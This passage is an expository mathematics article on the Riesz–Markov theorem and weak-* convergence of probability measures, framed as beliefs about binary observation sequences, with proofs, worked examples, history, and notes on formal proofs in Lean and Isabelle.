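# Weak-* convergence of measures and the Riesz–Markov theorem: beliefs as expectations of continuous functions

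## Beliefs, continuous functions and the spaces they are defined on

A probability measure assigns a probability to every event, and we can use these probabilities to compute the expectation, or average value, of a numerical function of the outcome. On a well-behaved space, the expectations of the continuous functions also determine the measure. The Riesz–Markov theorem states that on a compact space every suitable assignment of expectations to the continuous functions comes from exactly one measure. The theorem belongs to functional analysis, but its main use in the theory of belief and decision is to supply a notion of closeness, the weak-* topology (read "weak star"). Two beliefs are close in this topology when they nearly agree on the expectations of finitely many continuous functions. Probabilists call convergence in this topology weak convergence.

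### The binary sequence space

Suppose an agent receives one observation, 0 or 1, at every time step forever. Its complete record is an infinite sequence x = x₁x₂x₃…, and the set of all such records is the binary sequence space. The distance between two different records is 2⁻ᵗ, where t is the first time at which they differ. Two records are therefore close when they start out the same for a long time. For example, 0110… and 0100… are 1/8 apart however they continue, because they first differ at time 3.

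A metric space is compact when every infinite list of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. In any infinite list of binary records, infinitely many entries share a first bit, infinitely many of those also share a second bit, and so on. If we pick one entry from each stage, each further down the list than the last, we get a subsequence that converges to the record made up of the shared bits.

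The argument works for any finite set of possible observations at each step. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* gives a more general version, for histories in which each step consists of an action and an observation from finite sets. It uses the distance γᵗ for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the base 2 is only a convenience. The unit interval [0,1] with its ordinary distance is also compact, but the real line is not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

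### Events and measures

A set is open when each of its points has some margin around it that lies inside the set. The event "a 1 appears at some time" is open because a record with a 1 at time 7 stays in the event whatever happens after time 7. A set is closed when it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, or equivalently when its complement is open. The event "a 1 appears at some time" is not closed, because 1000…, 01000…, 001000… all belong to it but their limit, the all-zero record, does not. The set containing only the all-zero record is closed. A finite stretch of observation is enough for the agent to confirm an open event that occurs or to rule out a closed event that fails.

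Sets that are both open and closed are called clopen. The important clopen sets in the binary sequence space are the prefix events, each consisting of all the infinite sequences that begin with a given finite string. If the string is 011, the agent knows after three observations whether the event has occurred. The only clopen subsets of the unit interval are the empty set and the whole interval. The subinterval [0,1/2], for example, is closed but not open, since there are points outside it arbitrarily close to 1/2.

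The Borel sets are the smallest collection that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. They include events that no finite record could confirm or refute, such as "infinitely many 1s appear". A Borel probability measure assigns each Borel set a number between 0 and 1 and assigns the whole space 1. The measure of a union of countably many disjoint Borel sets is the sum of their measures. The fair-coin measure gives every prefix event of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the uniform measure on [0,1] gives each interval its length. The point mass at x puts probability 1 on x. Δ(X) denotes the set of all Borel probability measures on X, and an agent's belief is an element of Δ(X).

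Not everyone accepts countable additivity as part of that definition. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Measure and integration on Boolean algebras of regular open subsets*, point out that theorems deriving expected-utility maximisation from axioms about choice usually yield a measure that is only finitely additive. Countable additivity requires further axioms, and they find no clear interpretation of these as either descriptions of behaviour or norms of rationality. This concern is much weaker on a compact space if only continuous functions matter, since the Riesz–Markov theorem then gives a countably additive measure with the same expectations, even if countable additivity was not assumed.

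### Functions and functionals

The expectation of a function f under a belief μ, written E_μ[f], is the integral of f with respect to μ. When f takes finitely many values, this is the sum of each value times its probability. The indicator function of an event equals 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, so its expectation is the event's probability. Another example is the discounted reward r(x) = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …, which counts each 1 as a reward and halves its value with every step of delay. Its expectation under the fair-coin measure is 1/2.

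C(X) denotes the set of continuous real-valued functions on X. A function on the binary sequence space is continuous if a long enough prefix determines its value to any desired accuracy. The discounted reward is continuous because two records that agree through time n have rewards at most 2⁻ⁿ apart. The indicator of any prefix event is also continuous. The indicator of "a 1 appears at some time" is not, because it equals 1 at the records 1000…, 01000…, 001000… and so on, but 0 at their limit, 000…. An indicator is continuous exactly when its event is clopen. The only continuous indicators on [0,1] are therefore the constants 0 and 1, so one can approximate the probability of an interval only with the expectations of continuous functions that change steeply between 0 and 1 near its endpoints.

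The sup norm measures the distance between two continuous functions by the largest gap between their values. On [0,1] the functions x and x² are 1/4 apart, with the largest gap at x = 1/2. The discounted reward and its own first n terms are 2⁻ⁿ apart, a gap that occurs when every later observation is a 1. An expectation is an average, so no belief can drive the expectations of two functions further apart than their sup-norm distance:

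|E_μ[f] − E_μ[g]| ≤ ‖f − g‖.

Cutting the discounted reward off after twenty steps thus changes its expectation by less than one part in a million, under any belief whatever.

A functional is a rule that assigns a number to each function in C(X). For example, the functional on C([0,1]) that sends f to f(1/2) is the expectation under the point mass at 1/2. A functional is linear if it preserves sums and scalar multiples, and positive if it assigns a nonnegative number to every nonnegative function. Every expectation is linear and positive, and assigns the value 1 to the constant function 1. Conversely, every functional with these three properties is an expectation, by the Riesz–Markov theorem.

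Many sensible functionals are not linear. One example sends each function to its minimum, which amounts to valuing the function as though the record that is worst for it were certain to occur. Let f equal 1 when the first observation is a 1 and 0 otherwise, and let g = 1 − f. Both have minimum 0, but f + g is the constant 1, whose minimum is 1. Expectations are additive, so no probability measure has these minimums as its expectations.

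### Two notions of closeness

For a single measure, then, the probabilities of events and the expectations of continuous functions carry the same information, but they suggest different criteria for when two beliefs are nearly the same.

Starting from events, the natural answer is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two beliefs give to any event:

d_TV(μ, ν) = sup |μ(A) − ν(A)|, over all Borel sets A.

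*On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence* (2026) gives the distance between two beliefs with densities as half the area between the densities. The probabilities differ most on the set where one density exceeds the other. For example, the uniform belief on [0,1] and the belief with density 2x are at distance 1/4, and their probabilities differ most on the event "x is greater than 1/2", which has probability 1/2 under the uniform belief and 3/4 under the other.

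The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … each represent certainty about a location, and these locations approach 1. Contrary to what one would expect, these beliefs do not approach the point mass at 1 in total variation. The event "the location is exactly 1" has probability 0 under each of them and probability 1 under the point mass at 1, so the distance is always 1, the largest possible value. But the expectations of a continuous f under these beliefs are f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), …, which approach f(1) by continuity.

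*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives one formula for many such distances. For a class H of test functions, the distance between two beliefs is the largest gap between their expectations of any function in H. If H consists of the indicators of all Borel events, this is total variation distance. If H consists of the functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points, it is the Wasserstein metric, under which the point masses above lie at distances 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 from the point mass at 1.

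Requiring the test functions to be continuous is not enough to avoid total variation distance. If H is the class of all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, the formula gives that distance again, because for any two distinct locations, however close, some continuous function equals 0 at one and 1 at the other. The Wasserstein metric avoids this by limiting how steep the functions can be. The weak-* topology avoids it by fixing a finite list of continuous functions first and requiring near agreement only on those, so nobody can choose a steeper function after seeing how close the beliefs are.

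The same contrast appears on the space of binary sequences, where it matters for learning. Suppose one coin is fair and another yields 1 with probability 0.501. The probability of ten 1s in a row is about 0.000977 for the first and 0.000996 for the second, and an agent would need hundreds of thousands of flips to tell the coins apart with any confidence. Yet their total variation distance on infinite sequences is 1, because the event "the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly one half", which only an infinite record could settle, has probability 1 under the fair coin and 0 under the other. The distance would still be 1 if the second coin's probability differed from one half by only a millionth.

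Total variation distance is still useful. If a sampling algorithm's output lies within total variation distance 0.01 of its target, it gets the probability of every event right to within 0.01. Weak-* closeness cannot give this guarantee. Gibbs and Su's *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* mentions the success of total variation in bounding how fast such algorithms and random walks converge. It also describes a walk whose total variation distance from its limit stays at 1, because the walker has finitely many possible positions after any number of steps, while the limiting distribution is uniform over a continuum. In a binary version, the first n bits are fair coin flips and every later bit is 0. As n grows, this belief converges to the fair-coin measure in the weak-* sense, and it agrees with that measure exactly on every prefix event of length up to n. But the total variation distance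 is 1 for every n, because the event "only finitely many 1s appear" has probability 1 under this belief and 0 under the fair-coin measure. The two notions of convergence coincide on a space with finitely many points.

### Who describes beliefs by expectations

Probabilists need weak convergence for limits like that of the walk, where discrete distributions approach a continuous one. Pivato and Vergopoulos give an economic reason to focus on continuous functions. They read the probability measure in expected-utility theory as the decision-maker's beliefs and the utility function as her desires, and they argue that in many settings most measurable functions of the state of the world are physically meaningless as plans, so only the continuous ones represent something a person could carry out. Beliefs can also be defined by expectations directly, without starting from a probability measure. In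 the Bayesian theory as *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* presents it, a person's belief consists of a fair price for each gamble, a reward that depends on an unknown outcome. The theory of imprecise probabilities lets her name separate buying and selling prices instead.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents due to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces the single probability measure with a more general functional. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy presented it as a way to deal with non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an agent that is sure it is watching independent flips of a coin of unknown bias, when the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. The agent's estimate of the chance of heads swings between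 roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each block it favours the outcome that is about to stop appearing. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead specify part of the environment and leave the rest open. In the simplest case it is a closed convex set of probability measures, which Appel and Kosoy (2025) call an imprecise belief in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, and the value of a function is its smallest expectation over the measures in the set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, take "closed" in the sense of the weak topology, called weak-* above. The general theory also attaches a constant to each measure to track value on histories that observation has ruled out. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. How much this helps depends on how much the hypotheses constrain the environment. A hypothesis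 that leaves everything open reduces to the minimum functional and guarantees only the value of the worst possible record. Implementation has barely begun. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first proof of concept, for decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

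## Recovering a probability measure from its expectations

The precise statement of the Riesz–Markov theorem, in full the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, is as follows. If X is a compact metric space and Φ is a positive linear functional on C(X) with Φ(1) = 1, then exactly one Borel probability measure μ on X satisfies

Φ(f) = ∫ f dμ for every f in C(X).

The functional thus determines the probability of every Borel event, including those whose indicators are not continuous. The condition Φ(1) = 1 only sets the total mass. For example, a positive linear functional with Φ(1) = 3 comes from exactly one measure of total mass 3.

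The theorem also holds on compact Hausdorff spaces, which need not have a distance. In such a space, any two distinct points lie in disjoint open sets, and any collection of open sets that covers the space has a finite subcollection that also covers it. On these spaces, the measure is unique only among regular measures. A measure is regular if the measure of each Borel set is both the infimum of the measures of the open sets containing it and the supremum of the measures of the compact sets inside it. Every finite Borel measure on a compact metric space is regular, so the metric version can omit this condition.

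Regularity matters, for example, on the space of all ordinals up to and including the first uncountable one, Ω. Every continuous function on this space is constant from some countable ordinal onwards. The functional that sends f to f(Ω) is the expectation under both the point mass at Ω and a non-regular measure that gives {Ω} probability 0.

If we drop positivity and require only that Φ be linear and continuous in the sup norm, then Φ is the integral against exactly one regular signed measure (a difference of two finite measures). These measures therefore make up the dual of C(X), which is the space of all continuous linear functionals on C(X).

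### A proof using regions between graphs

The indicator of A usually lies outside C(X), so we usually can't find μ(A) by evaluating Φ at that indicator. *The Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the situation as having the integral and wanting the measure.

The usual proof, which *Another Riesz Representation Theorem* (2018) gives for the metric case, approximates indicators from below. It defines the size of an open set O as the supremum of Φ(f) over the continuous f with values between 0 and 1 that vanish outside O, and the size of any other set as the infimum of the sizes of the open sets containing it. Most of the proof shows that the sizes of a set's parts inside and outside O add up to the size of the whole set. This step needs a test function for each part. The two functions overlap slightly near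 the boundary, where their sum can exceed 1, so the proof divides both by 1+δ.

*A Quick Proof of the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani Representation Theorem* (Majer and Mantegazza, 2025) avoids this by adding a dimension. If we knew μ, we could measure the region between the graphs of two functions u ≤ v using μ along X and ordinary length in the vertical direction. Its area would be ∫(v − u) dμ. This integral equals Φ(v − u), which we can compute without knowing μ. So we can assign areas to such regions first and then extract μ from them.

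We first need a bound on Φ. Positivity makes Φ preserve inequalities, since g − f ≥ 0 implies Φ(g) − Φ(f) ≥ 0. Every f lies between the constants −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, and so

|Φ(f)| ≤ Φ(1)‖f‖ = ‖f‖.

Continuity of Φ in the sup norm is therefore a consequence of positivity and not an extra assumption.

For continuous u ≤ v, let R(u,v) be the set of pairs (x,t) with u(x) ≤ t < v(x), and define its size as ρ(R(u,v)) = Φ(v − u). Different pairs of functions can describe the same region (any pair with u = v describes the empty one), but they give it the same size because the region determines the height v(x) − u(x) above each x. Above a given x, each region is a half-open interval, possibly empty. The intersection of two such intervals is another, and removing one from the other leaves at most two disjoint ones. We can write the new endpoints as maxima and minima of the original functions, so they are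 also continuous in x. The intersection of two regions is therefore a region, and their difference is a union of at most two disjoint regions. This makes the family of regions a semiring, which is the kind of family we need to apply Carathéodory's extension theorem.

That theorem also requires countable additivity. Suppose countably many disjoint regions R(u₁,v₁), R(u₂,v₂), … fill R(u,v). Above each x, the corresponding intervals fill the interval from u(x) to v(x), so their lengths sum to v(x) − u(x). Let f = v − u and f_k = (v₁ − u₁) + … + (v_k − u_k). The functions f_k are continuous and increase to f at every point. By linearity, Φ(f_k) is the total size of the first k regions, so we need Φ(f_k) to converge to Φ(f).

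If continuous functions converge to 0 at every point, the values of a positive linear functional on them need not converge to 0. One example is the integral over [0,1], applied to the triangular functions of height n on the base from 0 to 2/n, for n ≥ 2. These functions converge to 0 at every point, but each has integral 1.

The convergence here is monotone, so we can use Dini's theorem: if continuous functions on a compact space converge monotonically at every point to a continuous limit, they converge uniformly, meaning in the sup norm. Majer and Mantegazza cite the theorem without proving it, but the proof is short. Let g_k = f − f_k, which decreases to 0 at every point, and fix ε > 0. Suppose that for every k there is a point x_k with g_k(x_k) ≥ ε. By compactness, some subsequence of the x_k converges to a point x. For any fixed m, all later k satisfy g_m(x_k) ≥ g_k(x_k) ≥ ε, so g_m(x)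 ≥ ε by continuity. This holds for every m, which contradicts g_m(x) converging to 0. Hence some g_k is below ε everywhere, and so are all the later ones.

The sentence in bold is where the proof uses compactness. (Compactness also makes every continuous function bounded, but on other spaces one could consider only bounded functions.) The step fails on the real line because the functions that rise from 0 at k to 1 at k + 1 and stay there decrease to 0 at every point as k increases, yet each has supremum 1.

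Uniform convergence and the bound on Φ now give 0 ≤ Φ(f) − Φ(f_k) ≤ ‖f − f_k‖ → 0, so ρ is countably additive, even though none of the conditions on Φ involved infinite sums. Majer and Mantegazza note that the same argument proves the Daniell–Stone theorem, which concerns functions on a set with no topology. That theorem assumes that Φ(f_k) → 0 whenever f_k decreases to 0 at every point. Dini's theorem makes this assumption unnecessary for continuous functions on a compact space. The Daniell–Stone theorem also requires the family of functions to be closed under maxima, minima and truncation at 1. Willem (2013), in *Epilogue*, dates the truncation condition to Stone in 1948.

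Carathéodory's theorem extends ρ to a measure ν on every set formed from the regions by complements and countable unions. The measure of such a set is the infimum of the total sizes of its countable covers by regions. The extension is unique because the bands X × [n, n+1), each of size Φ(1) = 1, cover X × ℝ.

To get back to X, define μ(E) = ν(E × [0,1)). We have to check that ν measures E × [0,1) for every Borel set E. If E is open and not all of X, let d(x) be the distance from x to the complement of E. This function is continuous, and it is positive exactly on E. The regions between 0 and min(n·d, 1) grow with n, and their union is E × [0,1). So ν measures that set, and

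μ(E) = lim Φ(min(n·d, 1)) as n → ∞.

The sets E for which the check succeeds are closed under complements and countable unions, so they include every Borel set. μ inherits countable additivity from ν, and μ(X) = Φ(1) = 1.

It remains to show that Φ(f) = ∫ f dμ. Moving a region up or down does not change v − u, so the region's size stays the same, and by uniqueness ν is also unchanged by vertical shifts. The slabs E × [0,½) and E × [½,1) therefore both have measure μ(E)/2. Finer slabs give ν(E × [0,c)) = c·μ(E) for every c ≥ 0. Now take f ≥ 0 and functions s_n, each with finitely many values, that increase to f. The region below s_n consists of finitely many slabs side by side, so its measure is the sum of each value times its probability, which is ∫ s_n dμ. These regions grow to the region below f, which has measure Φ(f). Hence Φ(f) = ∫ f dμ for f ≥ 0, and adding a constant extends this to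 functions with negative values.

The formula for μ(E) also shows that μ is unique. The functions min(n·d, 1) increase to the indicator of E, so any measure with the same expectations as μ agrees with μ on every open set and, by regularity, on every Borel set.

We used the metric to define the function d. (We also used it to take subsequences in Dini's theorem, but an argument with open covers would also work.) In a general compact Hausdorff space, there may be no continuous function that is positive exactly on a given open set. The construction then produces a measure only on the Baire sets, the smallest collection that makes every continuous function measurable, and Majer and Mantegazza need a separate topological argument to extend it to the Borel sets. In their example, X consists of uncountably many isolated points and one further point ∞, and every open set containing ∞ leaves out only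 finitely many points. A continuous function on X can differ from its value at ∞ at only countably many points, so {∞} is a Borel set but not a Baire set.

### Finding a point mass

Consider the functional on C([0,1]) given by

Φ(f) = ½f(0) + ½∫₀¹ f(x) dx.

It is linear and positive, and Φ(1) = 1. To find the probability of the point 0, take the test functions h_n(x) = max(0, 1 − nx), which fall from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/n. They decrease to the indicator of {0}. Each has integral 1/(2n), so

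Φ(h_n) = ½ + 1/(4n).

This is 0.525 for n = 10 and 0.5025 for n = 100, and the limit is ½, so the point 0 has probability ½. Narrowing triangles centred at any other point give a limit of 0, because they eventually vanish at 0 and their integrals shrink to 0. Continuous approximations to the indicator of an interval [a,b] with a > 0 give (b − a)/2 in the limit. The measure is therefore an equal mixture of the point mass at 0 and the uniform measure.

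No finite number of these values would prove that the point mass exists. Since h_n is at least as large as the indicator of {0}, Φ(h_n) is only an upper bound on the probability of 0. If we spread the probability of ½ at 0 evenly over the interval from 0 to 10⁻⁶, the value for n = 100 would barely change, from 0.5025 to 0.502475, but the probability of 0 would drop from ½ to zero.

### Building a belief from prefix probabilities

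On the binary sequence space it is easier to specify a belief by the probabilities of prefix events than by expectations. Let p(w) be the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string w. A table of these numbers is consistent if the empty string has probability 1, no entry is negative, and every string w satisfies

p(w) = p(w0) + p(w1),

where w0 and w1 are its two extensions by one symbol. Every consistent table comes from exactly one probability measure. To show this, we turn the table into a functional and apply the theorem.

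If g depends only on the first n symbols, we define Φ(g) as the sum of g(w)p(w) over all strings w of length n. Treating g as a function of the first n + 1 symbols gives the same value, because p is consistent. Φ is linear and positive on these functions, so |Φ(g)| ≤ ‖g‖.

To extend Φ to the other continuous functions, we use the fact that every f in C(X) is a uniform limit of functions of finitely many symbols. Let f_n(x) be the value of f at the sequence that agrees with x for n symbols and is 0 from then on. If f_n did not converge uniformly to f, there would be an ε > 0 and, for infinitely many n, a sequence y_n with |f(y_n) − f_n(y_n)| ≥ ε. By compactness, some subsequence of the y_n converges to a point y. The truncated versions of these y_n also converge to y, because the nth agrees with y_n for n symbols. Since f is continuous, f(y_n) and f_n(y_n) both converge to f(y) along the subsequence,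 which is a contradiction. When f is the discounted reward, f_n is the sum of its first n terms.

Since |Φ(f_m) − Φ(f_n)| ≤ ‖f_m − f_n‖, the numbers Φ(f_n) converge, and their limit is the only value of Φ(f) compatible with linearity and positivity. The extended functional is still positive because every f_n is nonnegative when f is. The theorem then gives exactly one measure representing Φ. This measure assigns each prefix event the probability in the table because the indicator of a prefix event is continuous.

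Laplace's rule of succession is an example. After n symbols of which k were 1s, it gives the next symbol probability (k+1)/(n+2) of being a 1. The first symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a symbol then repeats with probability 2/3, so the strings of length two have these probabilities:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

At length three, 000 and 111 have probability 1/4 each and the other six strings have 1/12 each. The probability of 01 is the sum of the probabilities of 010 and 011, since 1/6 = 1/12 + 1/12. Every string's probability is likewise the sum of the probabilities of its two one-digit extensions, because the rule's probabilities for 0 and 1 after any string add to 1.

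In general, a string of length n with k 1s has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. This equals the integral of θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over θ from 0 to 1, which is the string's probability if we draw a coin's bias θ uniformly from [0,1] and flip that coin forever. By uniqueness, Laplace's rule and the coin of unknown bias are the same belief. So the table also determines the probabilities of events that no finite string settles. For example, the long-run frequency of 1s lies between 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.1.

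The expectation of the discounted reward r is ½ under both Laplace's rule and a fair coin. The two beliefs differ in the expectation of r², which is 7/18 under Laplace's rule and 1/3 under the fair coin. Truncating r after n symbols changes r² by at most 2·2⁻ⁿ, so the table's entries for strings of length ten are enough to compute either expectation of r² to within 0.002.

Any fault in a table can be found by checking strings up to some finite length. Suppose p(0) = 0.5 but p(00) = 0.3 and p(01) = 0.1. Then the function that is 1 if the first symbol is 0, and 0 otherwise, has expectation 0.5 computed from strings of length one but 0.4 computed from strings of length two, so the table does not define a functional. If an agent treats the entries as fair prices, we can sell it a bet on 0 for 0.5 and buy bets on 00 and 01 from it for 0.4 in total. The payoffs cancel, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever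 happens.

A table can have a negative entry even when all the sums are correct, as with p(0) = 0.5, p(00) = 0.6 and p(01) = −0.1. The table then defines a linear functional on the functions of finitely many symbols, but the functional is not positive, because its value on the indicator of the prefix 01 is −0.1. Such a functional may not even come from a signed measure. Suppose each symbol independently has "probability" 1.5 of being 0 and −0.5 of being 1. All the sums are correct, but the absolute values of the entries at length n add up to 2ⁿ, so the functional is unbounded and no signed measure represents it.

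Checking finitely many entries cannot confirm a whole table, though it can reveal an error. If the entries for strings up to length n are consistent, they extend to a full belief, for instance by treating each later bit as a fair coin flip, but the table's own entries for longer strings may still be faulty.

### From Riesz to Kakutani

The search for such representations predates the general theory of measure. *The shaping of the Riesz representation theorem* (1984) traces it to 1880 and names Volterra, Hadamard and Fréchet among the influences on Frigyes Riesz. Willem recounts that Hadamard showed in 1903 that every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on an interval is a limit of ordinary integrals of f against a sequence of weight functions. Hadamard obtained the weights by applying the functional to narrow bell curves centred at each point. In 1909 Riesz found a representation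 that uses a single function instead of a sequence.

Riesz (1949), in *L'évolution de la notion d'intégrale depuis Lebesgue*, described how he came to his representation theorem. He and Fréchet had independently shown that every continuous linear functional on the square-integrable functions is an integral against a fixed function. He then asked whether every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on [a,b] could also be written as ∫ f(x)a(x) dx. Evaluation at a point x₀ is a continuous linear functional that cannot be written this way. Triangular functions of height 1 centred at x₀ with ever narrower bases all have the value 1 at x₀, but their integrals against any fixed integrable function a tend to 0.

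Riesz therefore turned to the Stieltjes integral. An ordinary integral is a limit of sums in which each value of f multiplies the length of a short interval, x_k − x_{k−1}. The Stieltjes integral ∫ f dα replaces that length with the increment α(x_k) − α(x_{k−1}) of a function α, so a jump in α gives positive weight to a single point. For the mixture in the earlier example, α(0) = 0 and α(x) = ½ + x/2 for x > 0, with a jump of ½ at 0. Riesz's theorem also covers functionals that are not positive, for which α is a function of bounded variation, the difference of two nondecreasing functions. In his lecture he acknowledged that Hadamard and Fréchet had answered the question before him with their sequences of integrals. He thought the most interesting consequence of his own answer was that it almost immediately gave Lebesgue the idea of incorporating the Stieltjes integral into the Lebesgue integral.

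Banach derived Riesz's theorem in 1932 from the Hahn–Banach theorem on extending linear functionals. Majer and Mantegazza credit him with the version for compact metric spaces in 1937, which they think needs no substantially new ideas beyond the case of an interval. Spaces without a metric were harder. The younger Andrei Markov obtained the first results for them in *On mean values and exterior densities* (Markoff, 1938), and Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem for all compact Hausdorff spaces in 1941.

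### Machine-checked versions

Several versions of the theorem, with different hypotheses, now have computer-checked proofs. *A Formal Proof Of The Riesz Representation Theorem* covers Riesz's original version in the proof assistant PVS. Much of that work went into showing that continuous functions on a closed interval have a Stieltjes integral with respect to any function of bounded variation. Hirata (2025), in *Riesz Representation Theorem*, followed the proof in Walter Rudin's textbook *Real and Complex Analysis*, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Mathlib, the mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean, has a version under *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals*.

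The Isabelle and Lean versions start from locally compact Hausdorff spaces (such as the real line), in which every point has a compact neighbourhood. They use continuous functions with compact support, meaning functions that vanish outside some compact set.

| Source | Space | Hypothesis on Φ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirata (Isabelle) | Locally compact Hausdorff | Positive and linear on functions with compact support | Exactly one Borel measure that is finite on compact sets and meets regularity conditions |
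| Hirata (Isabelle) | Compact Hausdorff | Positive and linear on all continuous functions | Exactly one finite Borel measure that meets the same regularity conditions |
| Hirata (Isabelle) | Compact metrizable | Positive and linear on all continuous functions, Φ(1) = 1 | Exactly one Borel probability measure |
| Mathlib (Lean) | Locally compact Hausdorff | Positive and linear on real functions with compact support | One-to-one correspondence with regular measures |

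Hirata's version for compact metrizable spaces with Φ(1) = 1 is the theorem for beliefs, and it has no regularity condition. He also proves that the expectations of continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 are enough to determine the measure. A user of Mathlib has to specialise its general version, which takes little work because on a compact metric space every continuous function has compact support and every finite Borel measure is regular.

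The Lean construction begins with compact sets, whereas the textbook proof begins with open sets. Mathlib's *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem* defines the size of a compact set K as the infimum of Φ(f) over nonnegative functions f that are at least 1 on K. The calculation with h_n above is the case K = {0}.

In *Riesz representation theorem*, Kudryashov (2024) asked other Lean users about an unfinished proof. Kalle Kytölä replied that Jesse Reimann had proved the compact Hausdorff case in an earlier version of Lean. The effort to add her work to the library had stalled; the library then lacked multiplication and subtraction for the nonnegative functions she used. Yoh Tanimoto had since proved the locally compact case directly.

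Lin (2025), in *Uniqueness in Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*, pointed out on 30 July 2025 that Mathlib had the existence of the measure but not its uniqueness, and announced a proof of uniqueness eight days later. Anyone checking a formal argument that relies on an older copy of the library should therefore make sure that it uses only existence.

Mathlib's documentation also warns against dropping the requirement that measures be finite on compact sets. Lean assigns the integral 0 to any function that is not integrable, so a measure that is infinite on every nonempty set gives every continuous function the integral 0, as the zero measure does.

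The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, the subject of *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025), gives another way to construct a measure for beliefs about infinite sequences. It builds the measure from the conditional probabilities of each next symbol, which Laplace's rule provides. The theorem needs no topology on the set of symbols, so it also applies where compactness fails.

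## Testing whether a sequence of beliefs converges

A sequence of beliefs μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … converges to a belief μ in the weak-* topology if the expectation of every continuous function converges. If E_n denotes expectation under μ_n, the condition is

E_n[f] → E_μ[f] for every f in C(X).

The topology is built from neighbourhoods. Given finitely many continuous functions f₁, …, f_k and a tolerance ε > 0, the corresponding basic neighbourhood of μ is the set of all beliefs ν with

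|E_ν[f_j] − E_μ[f_j]| < ε for j = 1, …, k.

A set of beliefs is open if it contains a basic neighbourhood of each of its members. *Completeness of the space of separable measures in the Kantorovich-Rubinshteĭn metric* (2024) uses neighbourhoods of the same form on arbitrary metric spaces, with bounded continuous functions.

A sequence of measures converges to μ exactly when it eventually enters every basic neighbourhood of μ and stays there. If the expectation of each continuous function converges to its expectation under μ, then each function on a neighbourhood's finite list has a time after which its expectation stays within ε of the limit. After the latest of these times, the sequence stays in the neighbourhood. An infinite list may have no latest time. For example, the point masses at 1/n converge to the point mass at 0, but the expectation of max(0, 1 − kx) comes within 0.1 of its limit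 only once n exceeds 10k, so no single n works for every k = 1, 2, 3, ….

### Checking a countable family of functions

There are uncountably many continuous functions, but we only need to check a dense family, meaning one that contains functions arbitrarily close to any given f in the sup norm. If g belongs to the family, then

|E_n[f] − E_μ[f]| ≤ 2‖f − g‖ + |E_n[g] − E_μ[g]|.

We first choose g to make the first term on the right small, and then go far enough along the sequence to make the second small. The factor 2 appears because each of the two beliefs has total mass 1. The argument would fail for measures whose masses grew without bound.

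On a compact metric space, C(X) has a countable dense family. On [0,1], the polynomials with rational coefficients are one such family. Expectation is linear, so beliefs on [0,1] converge exactly when all their moments, the expectations of x, x², x³, …, converge. The first moment alone is not enough, since the point mass at ½ has the same mean as the belief that gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each.

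We can also run this test without knowing the limit. If E_n[g] converges for every g in a dense family, the same kind of estimate shows that E_n[f] converges for every continuous f. The limit is linear in f, nonnegative when f is nonnegative, and equal to 1 when f is the constant 1. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, exactly one belief has these limits as its expectations, and the sequence converges to that belief.

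On the binary sequence space, the functions that depend on finitely many symbols are dense in the continuous functions, as the construction of beliefs from prefix probabilities showed. Each is a finite linear combination of indicators of prefix events, so beliefs on this space converge exactly when the probability of every prefix event converges. *Almost 1-1 extensions of Furstenberg-Weiss type and test for amenability* (2024) proves the equivalent statement for clopen events on any Cantor space, including this one.

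For example, we can modify Laplace's rule of succession so that after n symbols, k of them 1s, the next symbol is a 1 with probability (k + a)/(n + 2a). Laplace's rule is the case a = 1, and larger values of a describe an agent who starts out more confident that the coin is nearly fair. For any fixed string, every factor in its probability tends to ½ as a grows, so these beliefs converge to the fair-coin measure. The probability of the prefix 11 is 0.333 for a = 1, 0.262 for a = 10 and 0.251 for a = 100, and its limit is 0.25.

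The prefix test depends on having finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, all the prefix probabilities can tend to 0. However, *The space of invariant measures for countable Markov shifts* (2019) shows that the test still works when we already know the limit is a probability measure.

### Checking the probabilities of events

It is often more natural to reason about events than about functions. The portmanteau theorem states that weak-* convergence of μ_n to μ is equivalent to each of the following conditions:

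- lim sup μ_n(F) ≤ μ(F) for every closed set F;
- lim inf μ_n(G) ≥ μ(G) for every open set G;
- μ_n(A) → μ(A) for every Borel set A whose boundary has probability 0 under μ.

A point is on the boundary of A if there are both points of A and points outside A arbitrarily close to it. The lim sup of a sequence is the largest limit of any subsequence, and the lim inf is the smallest.

To prove the closed-set condition, we trap the indicator of F under continuous functions. Let F be closed and nonempty, let d(x,F) be the distance from x to the nearest point of F, and let

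h_k(x) = max(0, 1 − k·d(x,F)).

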